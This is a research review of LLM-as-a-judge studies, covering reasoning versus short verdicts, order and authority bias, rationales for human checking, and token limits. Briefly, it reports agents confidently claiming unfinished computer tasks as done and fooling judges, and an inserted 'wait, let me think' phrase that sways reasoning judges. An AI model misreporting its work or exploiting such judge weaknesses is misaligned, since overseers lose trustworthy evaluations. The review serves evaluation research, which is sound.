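*Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested five models as proof graders on two sets of competition solutions that people had graded. Asking a judge to reason freely before scoring had no significant effect on its agreement with the human grades, and often made its scores less consistent. This is discouraging, because one unjustified step can ruin a long proof, so reasoning should help here more than in almost any other grading task. Judges given a structure for their reasoning often agreed with the human grades more than judges that weren't asked to reason. The most reliable method was to have the judge compare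 the student's solution with a reference in a single pass, which ranked in the top three on every model and first on three of them.

This doesn't mean that a bare score is as good as a reasoned one, because the pattern was strongest for models built to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, which normally writes a long reasoning trace whatever the prompt asks for. For such a model, the experiment mostly shows that a second, visible round of free-form reasoning adds little to the first. A judge that has found a mistake also has to decide how many points to deduct for it. A set structure could plausibly help with that decision where more free-form reasoning wouldn't.

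Adding structure doesn't reliably help either. Huang and colleagues had their legal judges write a short rubric for each question before comparing the answers. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, lost almost 9 points, while the other four judges changed by −0.9 to +1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the rubrics were too generic, focusing more on clarity and completeness than on the legal issue.

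*Mixture of Graders* compared 13 ways of grading proofs, including direct scores and structured reasoning, on one of the same benchmarks and a 500-problem set. Comparison with a reference again did best on average, but in hindsight some other method was best in 76% of cases. This is weaker evidence for choosing a method to suit each problem than it seems, because with 13 methods, chance alone would often put another one ahead. If all 13 were equally good and exactly one came out best each time, any given method would miss first place in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%.

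Even with thinking on, the judges still do worse than people at this task. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement and penalises large gaps between grades more than small ones. The researchers tested 20 models, using thinking versions by default and high effort where they could set it, and none reached 0.76.

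One proof-grading method got better results by changing what the model reasoned about. The model first argues for every possible grade, then judges those arguments, spending more effort on the grades still in contention. Its agreement with the experts was 26.4% higher than an earlier grading system's, with the same underlying model. Performance in proof grading can therefore depend heavily on what the model uses its reasoning for, as well as on whether it gives reasons at all.

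### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

A stronger model can do more in a single pass, so it should lose less when it stops writing. Some of the evidence fits this. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had 27 models judge whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer, such as editing a file or finding something on a website. Human annotators labelled 1,019 of these runs as successes or failures. A judge read the agent's actions and stated reasoning, looked at the last five screenshots, and ruled. Five of the models ran at more than one level of thinking:

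| Judge | Lower setting | Higher setting | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | no thinking | thinking | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | no thinking | thinking | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | very high | maximum | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | very high | maximum | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | very high | 1.37 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that extra thinking helps the weakest judge most and the best ones hardly at all. But the lower thinking setting was not the same for every judge. Only the two Qwen judges went from no thinking to thinking. The Claude judges went from a high level of thinking to a higher one, so their results don't show what they would lose without it. The prompt also asked every judge for a brief thought before the verdict, so even the Qwen judges gave some reasoning at the lower setting.

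It seems clear that more thinking doesn't fix these judges' main fault, which is to accept a run as a success when the agent stopped short of the goal. That mistake makes up two-thirds of their errors. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right only 69.7% of the time, exactly what it would have scored by calling every run a failure. The judges rely heavily on the agent's own account, and a confident claim to have finished misleads them however long they consider it. But removing the agent's text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average.

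*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a second study of computer tasks, gives a different answer. It used three OpenAI models as judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (largest to smallest), and ran each at six levels of reasoning from none to maximum. The judge labelled every step of an agent's run, which often had hundreds of steps, with the subgoal the step was for, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. With reasoning off, Sol wrote about 2,070 tokens per task. Human annotators produced about 220 labels per task, which leaves roughly nine tokens per label and hardly any room for reasons. This comparison comes closer than any other here to testing a bare verdict.

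The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives the "yes" and "no" labels equal weight:

| Judge | All labels: none | All labels: low | All labels: maximum | Completion: none | Completion: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 78.4 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2 | 75.6 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.0 | 70.6 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 93.3 |

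Sol, the largest of the three, was the best judge with reasoning at maximum but lost the most when reasoning was turned off. Its score for recognising a completed subgoal fell by more than 26 points, and it became a worse judge overall than Terra. Going from no reasoning to maximum multiplied Sol's output by almost six but raised the total bill by only a third, from $189 to $250, because the screenshots made the prompts so long.

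More reasoning didn't always help. Terra and Luna did slightly better with no reasoning than with a little, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a low setting may cut the model's thinking short. Sol also got worse at recognising infeasible subgoals, apparently because it became better at imagining ways to achieve them. People marked 15.3% of subgoals as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% with reasoning off and 5.1% with reasoning at maximum.

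The two studies are easier to reconcile if the first bit of reasoning matters more than the rest. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that judges including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were right 96.5% of the time at their default effort and 96.4% at low effort, but neither setting turns reasoning off. In proof grading, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84% of 200 proofs whether it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens or 10,400, though the longer reasoning cost four times as much. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, improved from 72% to 84% when its effort was raised from minimal.

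*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) also shows that a little reasoning can bring most of the gain. It tests how reliably models solve problems that people find simple. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no thinking and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that gain. If judging works similarly, studies that compare low effort with high will make reasoning look almost useless to a strong judge, even where removing it completely would seriously reduce the judge's accuracy.

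Outside researchers can't run the decisive comparison on the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because users can't switch off these models' reasoning.

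## Do written reasons bring verdicts closer to human preferences or make them more consistent?

When a judge compares two summaries or two pieces of advice, there is often no correct answer, and people disagree too. Researchers then check whether the judge's verdicts match human preferences, or at least stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) tested whether short rationales improve AI judges' agreement with people. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve AI judges then made the same choices, either on all five criteria in one call or on each criterion in a separate call. In both setups,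 they either gave only verdicts or first explained each verdict in a sentence or two.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because 94.6% of the human labels for safety are ties. Mikhailov and colleagues mainly use macro-F1, the measure behind the GPT-5.6 results for computer tasks. Precision is the share of the judge's uses of a label that match the annotator's, and recall here is the share of the annotator's uses that the judge finds. For each label,

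F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average over A, B and tie. Suppose 90 pairs out of 100 are ties. A judge that always answers "tie" is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0.947 for ties and 0 for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is only 0.316, or 31.6 on a scale of 100. The best judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4 when it ruled on all the criteria in one call without rationales.

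Asking for rationales changed macro-F1 by these amounts, in points:

| Judges included | All criteria in one call | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | +1.4 | −1.5 |
| Only judge–language combinations with at most 15% invalid verdicts | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| Only the seven judges with at least 90% valid verdicts throughout | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The gain in the first row comes from the weakest judges. The researchers' program often couldn't extract a verdict from the output of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, and the benchmark counts each missing verdict as an error. With rationales in a joint call, the share of valid verdicts from these three rose by 10.9 points and their macro-F1 by 7.0. Six of the other nine judges did worse, and by subtraction the nine lost about half a point on average.

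So part of the gain comes from better formatting, but probably not all of it. Across the twelve judges, accuracy rose by 2.4 points when invalid verdicts were counted as errors and by 2.1 points when they were excluded. The second row of the table supports the same conclusion. The weak judges' readable verdicts also seem to have improved, though this comparison is imprecise because the readable cases differ between the two conditions.

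For the seven reliable judges, writing a rationale didn't help in joint calls and did some harm in separate ones. At least two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason before answering by default, so their written rationales came on top of hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain the result, because the seven also include models that don't do this by default, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

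In separate calls, rationales lowered macro-F1 most for truthfulness, by 4.6 points, and hardly changed it for naturalness and overall quality. Annotators saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs, but even without rationales the judges chose ties far less often than people did. A judge that has to write about which response is more truthful may well come up with a difference, and a call devoted to one criterion leaves more room for this. Rationales in separate calls were about twice as long as in joint calls (65 words against 33).

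All these effects are small compared with the effect of the prompt's wording. For a given judge and language, the best and worst of three prompts differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average, depending on the criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues also chose the prompt for each language based on its results without rationales on the same pairs, which may have given bare verdicts a slight advantage. Each label comes from one annotator and was reviewed by a second person, so nobody knows how closely two independent annotators would agree.

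### Translations and summaries

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared models instead of prompts. It paired each reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason before it answers, and measured how well each model's scores for summaries and translations correlated with human ratings. The summaries were of news articles, and people had rated them for coherence, consistency with the article, relevance and fluency. The translations were from English into German and from Hebrew and Chinese into English. The table gives the average correlation over the four qualities for summaries and over the three language pairs for translations. Models whose names begin with "R1" are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

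| Reasoning model | Counterpart | Summaries, reasoning | Summaries, counterpart | Translation, reasoning | Translation, counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351 | 0.399 | 0.401 | 0.465 |
| R1-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315 | 0.375 | 0.412 | 0.511 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.477 |
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 | 0.228 | 0.348 | 0.411 |
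| o3-mini, high effort | GPT-4o-mini | 0.337 | 0.346 | 0.522 | 0.444 |

The reasoning model did worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The paired models also differ in their training, which weakens this as evidence against reasoning, and Larionov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini is only their best guess at o3-mini's counterpart. For translation, every judge was also prompted to identify the errors and then base its score on them, so the models in the "counterpart" column had some written work to rely on too.

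Comparing o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort is cleaner because the model stays the same. High effort raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.471 to 0.577 for English to German translation and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese to English, with almost no change for Hebrew. For summaries, the average correlation went from 0.335 to 0.337. Translation errors are mostly local, so a judge can check the text phrase by phrase and add up the errors. Problems with coherence and fluency probably don't break down into separate errors this way.

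Reasoning models judged a summary's consistency with its source article better than their non-reasoning counterparts in only two of the five pairs, though this quality ought to gain the most from reasoning because it involves checking claims one at a time. Larionov and colleagues single it out as a strength of reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 did score far higher on it than DeepSeek-V3 (0.565 against 0.331). But o3-mini scored much lower than GPT-4o-mini (about 0.24 against 0.43).

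At high effort, o3-mini wrote longer reasoning when it gave a translation a low score (a correlation of −0.474), but longer reasoning was only weakly linked to smaller errors (−0.118). The choice of judge hardly mattered for deciding which of two translation systems was better overall. Every model in the study, with or without reasoning, picked the better system between 90% and 95% of the time.

### Order and coherence

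Human labels are expensive and noisy, so some researchers test whether a judge agrees with itself. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE that needs no labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. Let *y*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the judge prefers answer *i* when it comes first, −1 if it prefers answer *j*, and 0 for a tie. If order has no influence, then *y*<sub>ij</sub> = −*y*<sub>ji</sub>. The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs that fail this test:

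IPI = (number of pairs with *y*<sub>ij</sub> ≠ −*y*<sub>ji</sub>) / 15

A judge can pass and still be incoherent. It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer it sees first, and no ranking of the three fits those verdicts. The second measure, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit some ranking, with ties allowed:

TOV = min<sub>O</sub> (number of verdicts with *y*<sub>ij</sub> ≠ *p*<sub>ij</sub>)

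Here *O* runs over all possible rankings, and *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the verdict that the ranking implies. Two verdicts in the circle of three must change to fit a ranking, because the judge gave each verdict twice.

The second measure, TOV, adds little information to the first, IPI. Any pair that fails the order test needs at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. On SAGE's harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an IPI of 0.250, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes per question in its TOV. Circular preferences were therefore rare, and nearly all the incoherence came from the order effect that IPI already measures.

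In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are close in quality. Feng and colleagues ran thirteen judges with a prompt that asked for an explanation before the verdict, then again with a prompt that forbade one. These are the percentages of pairs that failed the order test, for eight of them:

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, no explanation | Hard, explained | Hard, no explanation |
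|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without explanations, ten of the thirteen judges became less stable on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less stable and six more stable. Average instability rose from 14.7% to 16.6% on the easy set and from 41.3% to 43.6% on the hard set, but some judges changed much more, in both directions.

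Feng and colleagues conclude that on hard pairs, weaker judges need the explanation while top models can do without it. The results only partly support this. DeepSeek-V3, one of their examples of a top model, had the third-worst instability of the thirteen judges on hard pairs when it gave explanations. GPT-4o-mini had the second-worst, and it also became steadier when it stopped explaining. Qwen3-4B, the smallest Qwen judge, hardly changed without explanations, while the much larger Qwen3-30B became far less stable. Chance doesn't explain these differences, since the two smaller Qwen judges had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points across ten repeated runs. But chance could explain the tiny changes in the Gemini models on hard pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also still reasons privately, even when the prompt forbids it.

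Explanations can make a judge less consistent, possibly because it writes a new one for every pair and so may apply different standards to the same question. Feng and colleagues tested this by having the judge write a single rubric for each question and reuse it for all 15 pairs. Fixing the standard in this way reduced instability by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, however. One that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both of SAGE's measures, as long as it called equal lengths a tie. Feng and colleagues defend SAGE as a stand-in for accuracy because, across the thirteen judges, instability and error rates on RewardBench 2 had a rank correlation of 0.89. But those judges range from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to do better on almost any test. The correlation doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3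 became more accurate, or only more consistent, when it stopped explaining its verdicts.

*PRIMEAPE* shows that a more consistent judge can agree less with people. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts and Qwen3-32B kept 68.1%, but Qwen3-32B agreed slightly better with people (a macro-F1 of 46.5 against 44.3).

People don't do well on SAGE either. On a sample of hard questions, human verdicts failed the order test in 33.2% of pairs, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The comparison is unfair to people because different annotators judged the two orders, so the human figure includes ordinary disagreement between individuals.

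### Popularity, authority and position

Reasoning could help a judge dismiss an irrelevant claim such as "most people prefer answer B", or it could give the claim more influence. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with judges that don't reason first, namely counterparts from the same families and GPT-4o. The researchers added either a false statement that the majority favoured the wrong answer or an appeal to authority in support of it. The table shows how many points of accuracy each judge lost. Losses from the majority claim are averaged over four sets of human preferences, and losses from the authority claim over four subjects with factual answers.

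| Judge | Reasons first? | Majority claim, preferences | Authority claim, facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| R1-Llama-70B | yes | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | no | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than others to a claimed majority on preference questions. Their figures slightly favor reasoning, though, because the reasoning model lost less accuracy in both model families. With appeals to authority, the effect of reasoning differed between the two families. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, resisted both kinds of pressure far better than either reasoning model, so reasoning isn't the main thing that protects a judge from such claims.

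The figures are also noisy. Before any manipulation, R1-Llama-70B got 37% of the mathematics questions right in the majority test and 57% in the authority test. When baseline scores vary this much, a difference on a single dataset is very weak evidence, and even the averages may be unreliable.

The same study reports that reasoning judges prefer whichever answer comes later, but its DeepSeek results suggest that this preference is a trait of the model family and that reasoning reduced it. Averaged over the four preference sets, DeepSeek-R1 was right 81% of the time when the better answer came second and 70% when it came first, a gap of 11 points. For the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, the gap was 34.5 points. Similarly, in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, small Qwen3 judges kept more of their verdicts under bias tests when thinking was on.

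Reasoning doesn't remove the effect of order, though. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave each of four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and forced them to choose a winner. The most consistent judge, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, picked the same position both times in 24% of pairs, meaning its preferred summary changed with the order. The figure was 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and choosing at random would give 50%.

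Presentation order can even affect the length of a judge's thinking trace. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared an original machine-learning research proposal with a version that contained a planted flaw. On items they judged correctly in both orders, several models wrote longer thinking traces and reported lower confidence when the original came second.

Reasoning models may also have a weakness that other judges don't share. Wang and colleagues found that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made these models significantly more likely to choose the later one. The phrase contains no information about either option, but it resembles the text that reasoning models learn to produce. The researchers suggest that training on such text leads the models to favour it.

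### What a reader can do with a rationale

Even if a rationale doesn't change the verdict, it gives a person something to check. How useful this is depends on whether the person can tell a rationale for a wrong verdict from a rationale for a right one.

Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators read 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the instruction or the responses, and name the verdict that each rationale supported. Where the judge had disagreed with the human label, the annotators recovered its wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. Where the judge had agreed with the label, they recovered its verdict from 85%. The reasoning contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of all the rationales, so looking for confused or half-hearted reasoning will catch very few errors.

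By an automatic measure, rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23% of what the human annotator had written about the same pair, compared with 36% to 39% for correct verdicts. But readers can notice what is missing only after forming their own view of the two responses, and people usually use an AI judge to avoid that work.

In one of the English examples, the question is about the unique selling points of a survey tool sold as online software. The annotator preferred response A for its richer, more detailed overview. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose B because A confused the general benefits of online software with features that distinguish one tool from its competitors. That objection is sensible, and some readers would choose B too. The benchmark counts a verdict as wrong when it differs from one person's label, so a persuasive rationale for a wrong verdict is sometimes a good argument for the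 other response.

Rationales are more useful to a reader who already knows what the judge should have found. In *Tampered ML*, when a judge picked the original proposal over the tampered one, Claude Opus 4.7 compared the judge's rationale with a description of the planted flaw to decide whether the judge had noticed it. Among the more capable judges, Claude Opus 4.6 had caught the flaw in 92.0% of these cases and the others in over 86%. In the remaining cases, the judge had made the right choice but had missed the flaw or only partly identified it. This could not be seen from the verdicts alone, and it matters to anyone who plans to use the judge on flaws that nobody planted.

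None of this shows whether people overrule a mistaken model more often when they see a rationale. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by the company's Gemini model was accurate. The verifier was a model that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and then gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the verifier was least confident, the human raters were right on 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the verifier.

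The researchers gave those 280 sentences to people along with ten versions of the verifier's output. Versions that included the verifier's explanation, label and confidence led people to rely on it too much. The version with only the search results and quoted evidence helped when the verifier was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people used that version to judge the uncertain sentences and the verifier judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. This implies that people using that version were right on roughly 85% of the uncertain sentences.

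*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer still answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. People with explanations also accepted more of the model's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and had higher overall accuracy (72.5% against 48.5%). These figures imply that the model was right about 60% of the time, so people did better than the model when they had explanations and worse than it when they saw only its answers.

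The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflict. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. An explanation of why a factual claim is true relies on further factual claims that the reader has to trust, and a quotation from a source is easier to check than an argument about it. If this is right, a rationale should help people overrule a judge of logic or reading comprehension, but help much less with a judge of facts unless it quotes its evidence. Even on the LSAT, people with explanations failed to recover from more than half of the model's mistakes.

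It's unclear whether showing people an alternative answer can substitute for a rationale. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was on 76 questions and could easily be due to chance.

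The benefit of such help may also fade. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained experience, the evidence alone stopped improving their accuracy, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict lowered it.

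## What happens when the verdict must fit in a few tokens or a fixed set of options?

In June 2026, Laddha and colleagues published a large test of verdicts squeezed into ten tokens. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, answered 32,412 questions on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Sixteen judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then ruled each answer correct or incorrect, which makes 64,824 judgments for each judge at each budget. A program checked the answers against the key to decide which verdicts were right. Thirteen judges could run with both 10 and 8,192 tokens, and these are the overall results for six of them:

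| Judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | 9.17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | 22.38 |

A judge that always ruled "correct" would have scored about 68%, because that share of the answers was right. Llama-3.2-1B scored below that at both budgets, and its 22-point gain only took it from far below to slightly below. Qwen2.5-7B also scored lower than such a judge would have on easy science questions. About 85% of the answers there were right, but only 61% of its ten-token verdicts were, so it must have rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers.

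In the ten-token setting, accepting wrong answers accounted for 60% to 65% of the best judges' errors. Fewer than a third of all the answers were wrong, so the gap between the two error rates was even wider. Although Phi-4's overall accuracy was near 90%, it accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers, while it rejected about 6% of the right ones.

### Does the kind of task decide which budget is better?

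Short verdicts did better on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges, and reasoned verdicts did better on general tasks for 8 of the 13. Among the stronger judges, the largest gain from reasoning was on WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, where Qwen3-4B rose from 71.43% to 94.55%. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the better token budget depends on the kind of task, not on the judge's ability.

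Their detailed results support this less strongly than the two matching counts do. When results are averaged over the datasets in each group, only four of the 13 judges did better both with short verdicts on mathematics and with reasoning on general tasks. Ability also seems to matter. On mathematics, all seven judges with at least 3.8 billion parameters did better with short verdicts, while five of the six smaller ones did worse. On WinoGrande, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91.55% to 75.49% when it reasoned, whereas Qwen3-4B improved.

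The advantage of short verdicts for the best judges also comes almost entirely from GSM-Plus, a set of altered school arithmetic problems that supplies about a third of the cases. It accounts for more than nine-tenths of the overall gain from ruling in ten tokens for Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. Phi-4 scored 96.98% on it with a short verdict and 90.32% with a reasoned one. Laddha and colleagues examined the errors of a smaller judge that also did worse with reasoning. In many of them, the answer had partly correct working but a wrong result, and the judge followed the working and accepted the result.

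That error is possible only because the judge's task was to compare a final answer with a reference answer. Both the short and long prompts included the reference answer and told the judge to ignore the steps. A single forward pass should be enough for that comparison, and a long rationale gives the judge more chances to consider the steps anyway. The result therefore supports ten-token verdicts for matching an answer to a key, but it provides very little evidence about checking a solution without one, which Laddha and colleagues leave for future work.

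Their explanation of the general tasks is also doubtful. They suggest that the judge needs reasoning to work out what the pronoun refers to, but the reference answer in the prompt already gave the right option. Qwen3-4B's short verdicts on WinoGrande were also much worse than those of Qwen3-1.7B (85.87%) and Qwen3-8B (93.84%), so the 23-point gain probably reflects a quirk of one model under one prompt.

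On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, the labels may be at fault. Nine combinations of judge and budget, from two model families, all scored between 79.2% and 79.8%. Judges choosing from a list that includes the right option should do better, and it is odd that their scores are so close. Perhaps the scoring program misread some of the answers, in which case no judge could have scored much above 80% at either budget.

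The two settings differed in more than length. For the five Qwen3 judges, the larger budget also came with thinking mode and random sampling, while the short verdicts always used the most likely token. The other eight judges had no thinking mode and used the most likely token in both settings. Of these eight, five did better on mathematics with short verdicts, while on general tasks four did better with short verdicts and four with the larger budget, so the supposed reversal between domains nearly disappears. We can't tell from this study whether 64 or 256 tokens would have been enough, because Laddha and colleagues tested no budget between 10 and 8,192 tokens for judges working alone.

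### Personas and open-ended scores

A short verdict might be easier to push around, since the judge has no room to reconsider. Laddha and colleagues tested this by giving five judges six different personas, such as a lenient teacher who awards partial credit or a highly critical academic reviewer. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in points, between the best and the worst persona:

| Judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
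|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.06 | 11.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.49 | 6.15 |

Reasoning made three judges more sensitive to the persona they were given and two less sensitive. The lenient teacher persona lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's short verdicts from 86.79% to 76.59%, apparently because the judge began to accept wrong answers with plausible working. When it could reason, the same persona lowered its accuracy by only 2.4 points. Phi-4-mini's accuracy stayed steady across personas when its verdicts were limited to ten tokens, but when it reasoned as the critical reviewer, its accuracy fell from 87.61% to 75.70% because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers.

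Combining judges added almost nothing to the score. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, and every debate between judges scored lower than its strongest member.

The study also had all 16 judges score summaries and conversations from 1 to 5. Phi-4 agreed best with human ratings of summaries (a rank correlation of 0.520) but came ninth on conversations (0.215). Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to think before it answers, scored 0.479 on summaries and came first on conversations with 0.570. Based on these results, Laddha and colleagues recommend reasoning-trained judges for open-ended scoring. But all the open-ended scoring used the larger token budget, so the results don't show the effect of a tight limit. Phi-4-Reasoning also beat Phi-4 only on conversations, where the reference ratings came from two large language models instead of people.

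### When the limit arrives before the verdict

A judge that always reasons before answering never reaches a verdict if its output is limited to ten tokens. Larger limits can also cut off the output before the verdict, and this is easier to miss because the judge still returns some verdicts.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Their models were solving problems, but the mechanism is the same for a judge, whose thinking and verdict also share one limit. Let *F*(*b*) be the share of replies that finish within a limit of *b* tokens, α<sub>c</sub> the accuracy of these replies, and α<sub>t</sub> the accuracy of the ones cut short. Then

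accuracy = *F*(*b*) · α<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *F*(*b*)) · α<sub>t</sub>

With a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its replies in thinking mode and got 99.0% of those right. Of the rest, it got 31.8% right. This gives 0.374 · 99.0 + 0.626 · 31.8 = 56.9%, while the same model without thinking scored 93.1%. If the two accuracies stayed the same, about 91% of the replies would have to finish before thinking broke even:

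(93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 0.91

In the experiment, scores with thinking caught up with scores without it only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens. Shorter limits hurt larger models more because they think for longer. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B finished 0.7% of its replies and scored 18.4% with thinking, against 95.5% without. A limit that works for a small judge can therefore sharply lower a better judge's score, and the researcher may conclude that the better judge is worse.

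A reply that stops halfway can still appear to contain a verdict. The last of Laddha and colleagues' six extraction rules takes the final "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. If the rationale is unfinished, this rule could record a passing remark about one step as the verdict on the whole answer.

Some systems prevent missing verdicts by limiting only the thinking. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a program that counts thinking tokens and, when they reach the budget, blocks every token except the one that ends the thinking. The model then has to answer. This guarantees a reply, but one based on unfinished reasoning. In He and colleagues' tests, such reasoning seemed to help mainly when it already contained the answer.

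Nie and colleagues instead give the unfinished reasoning to a separate answering step with its own token limit. On 500 competition-level problems, ordinary thinking with a 4,096-token limit scored 71.0%. A method that first tried each problem without thinking, and used the separate step when later thinking ran out of tokens, scored 74.0%.

A higher token limit is often the simplest remedy. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse, but average use rose by only 2.9 tokens. A model that stops well before the limit uses no extra tokens when the limit is raised, so a generous limit adds little computation for a judge that writes short replies.

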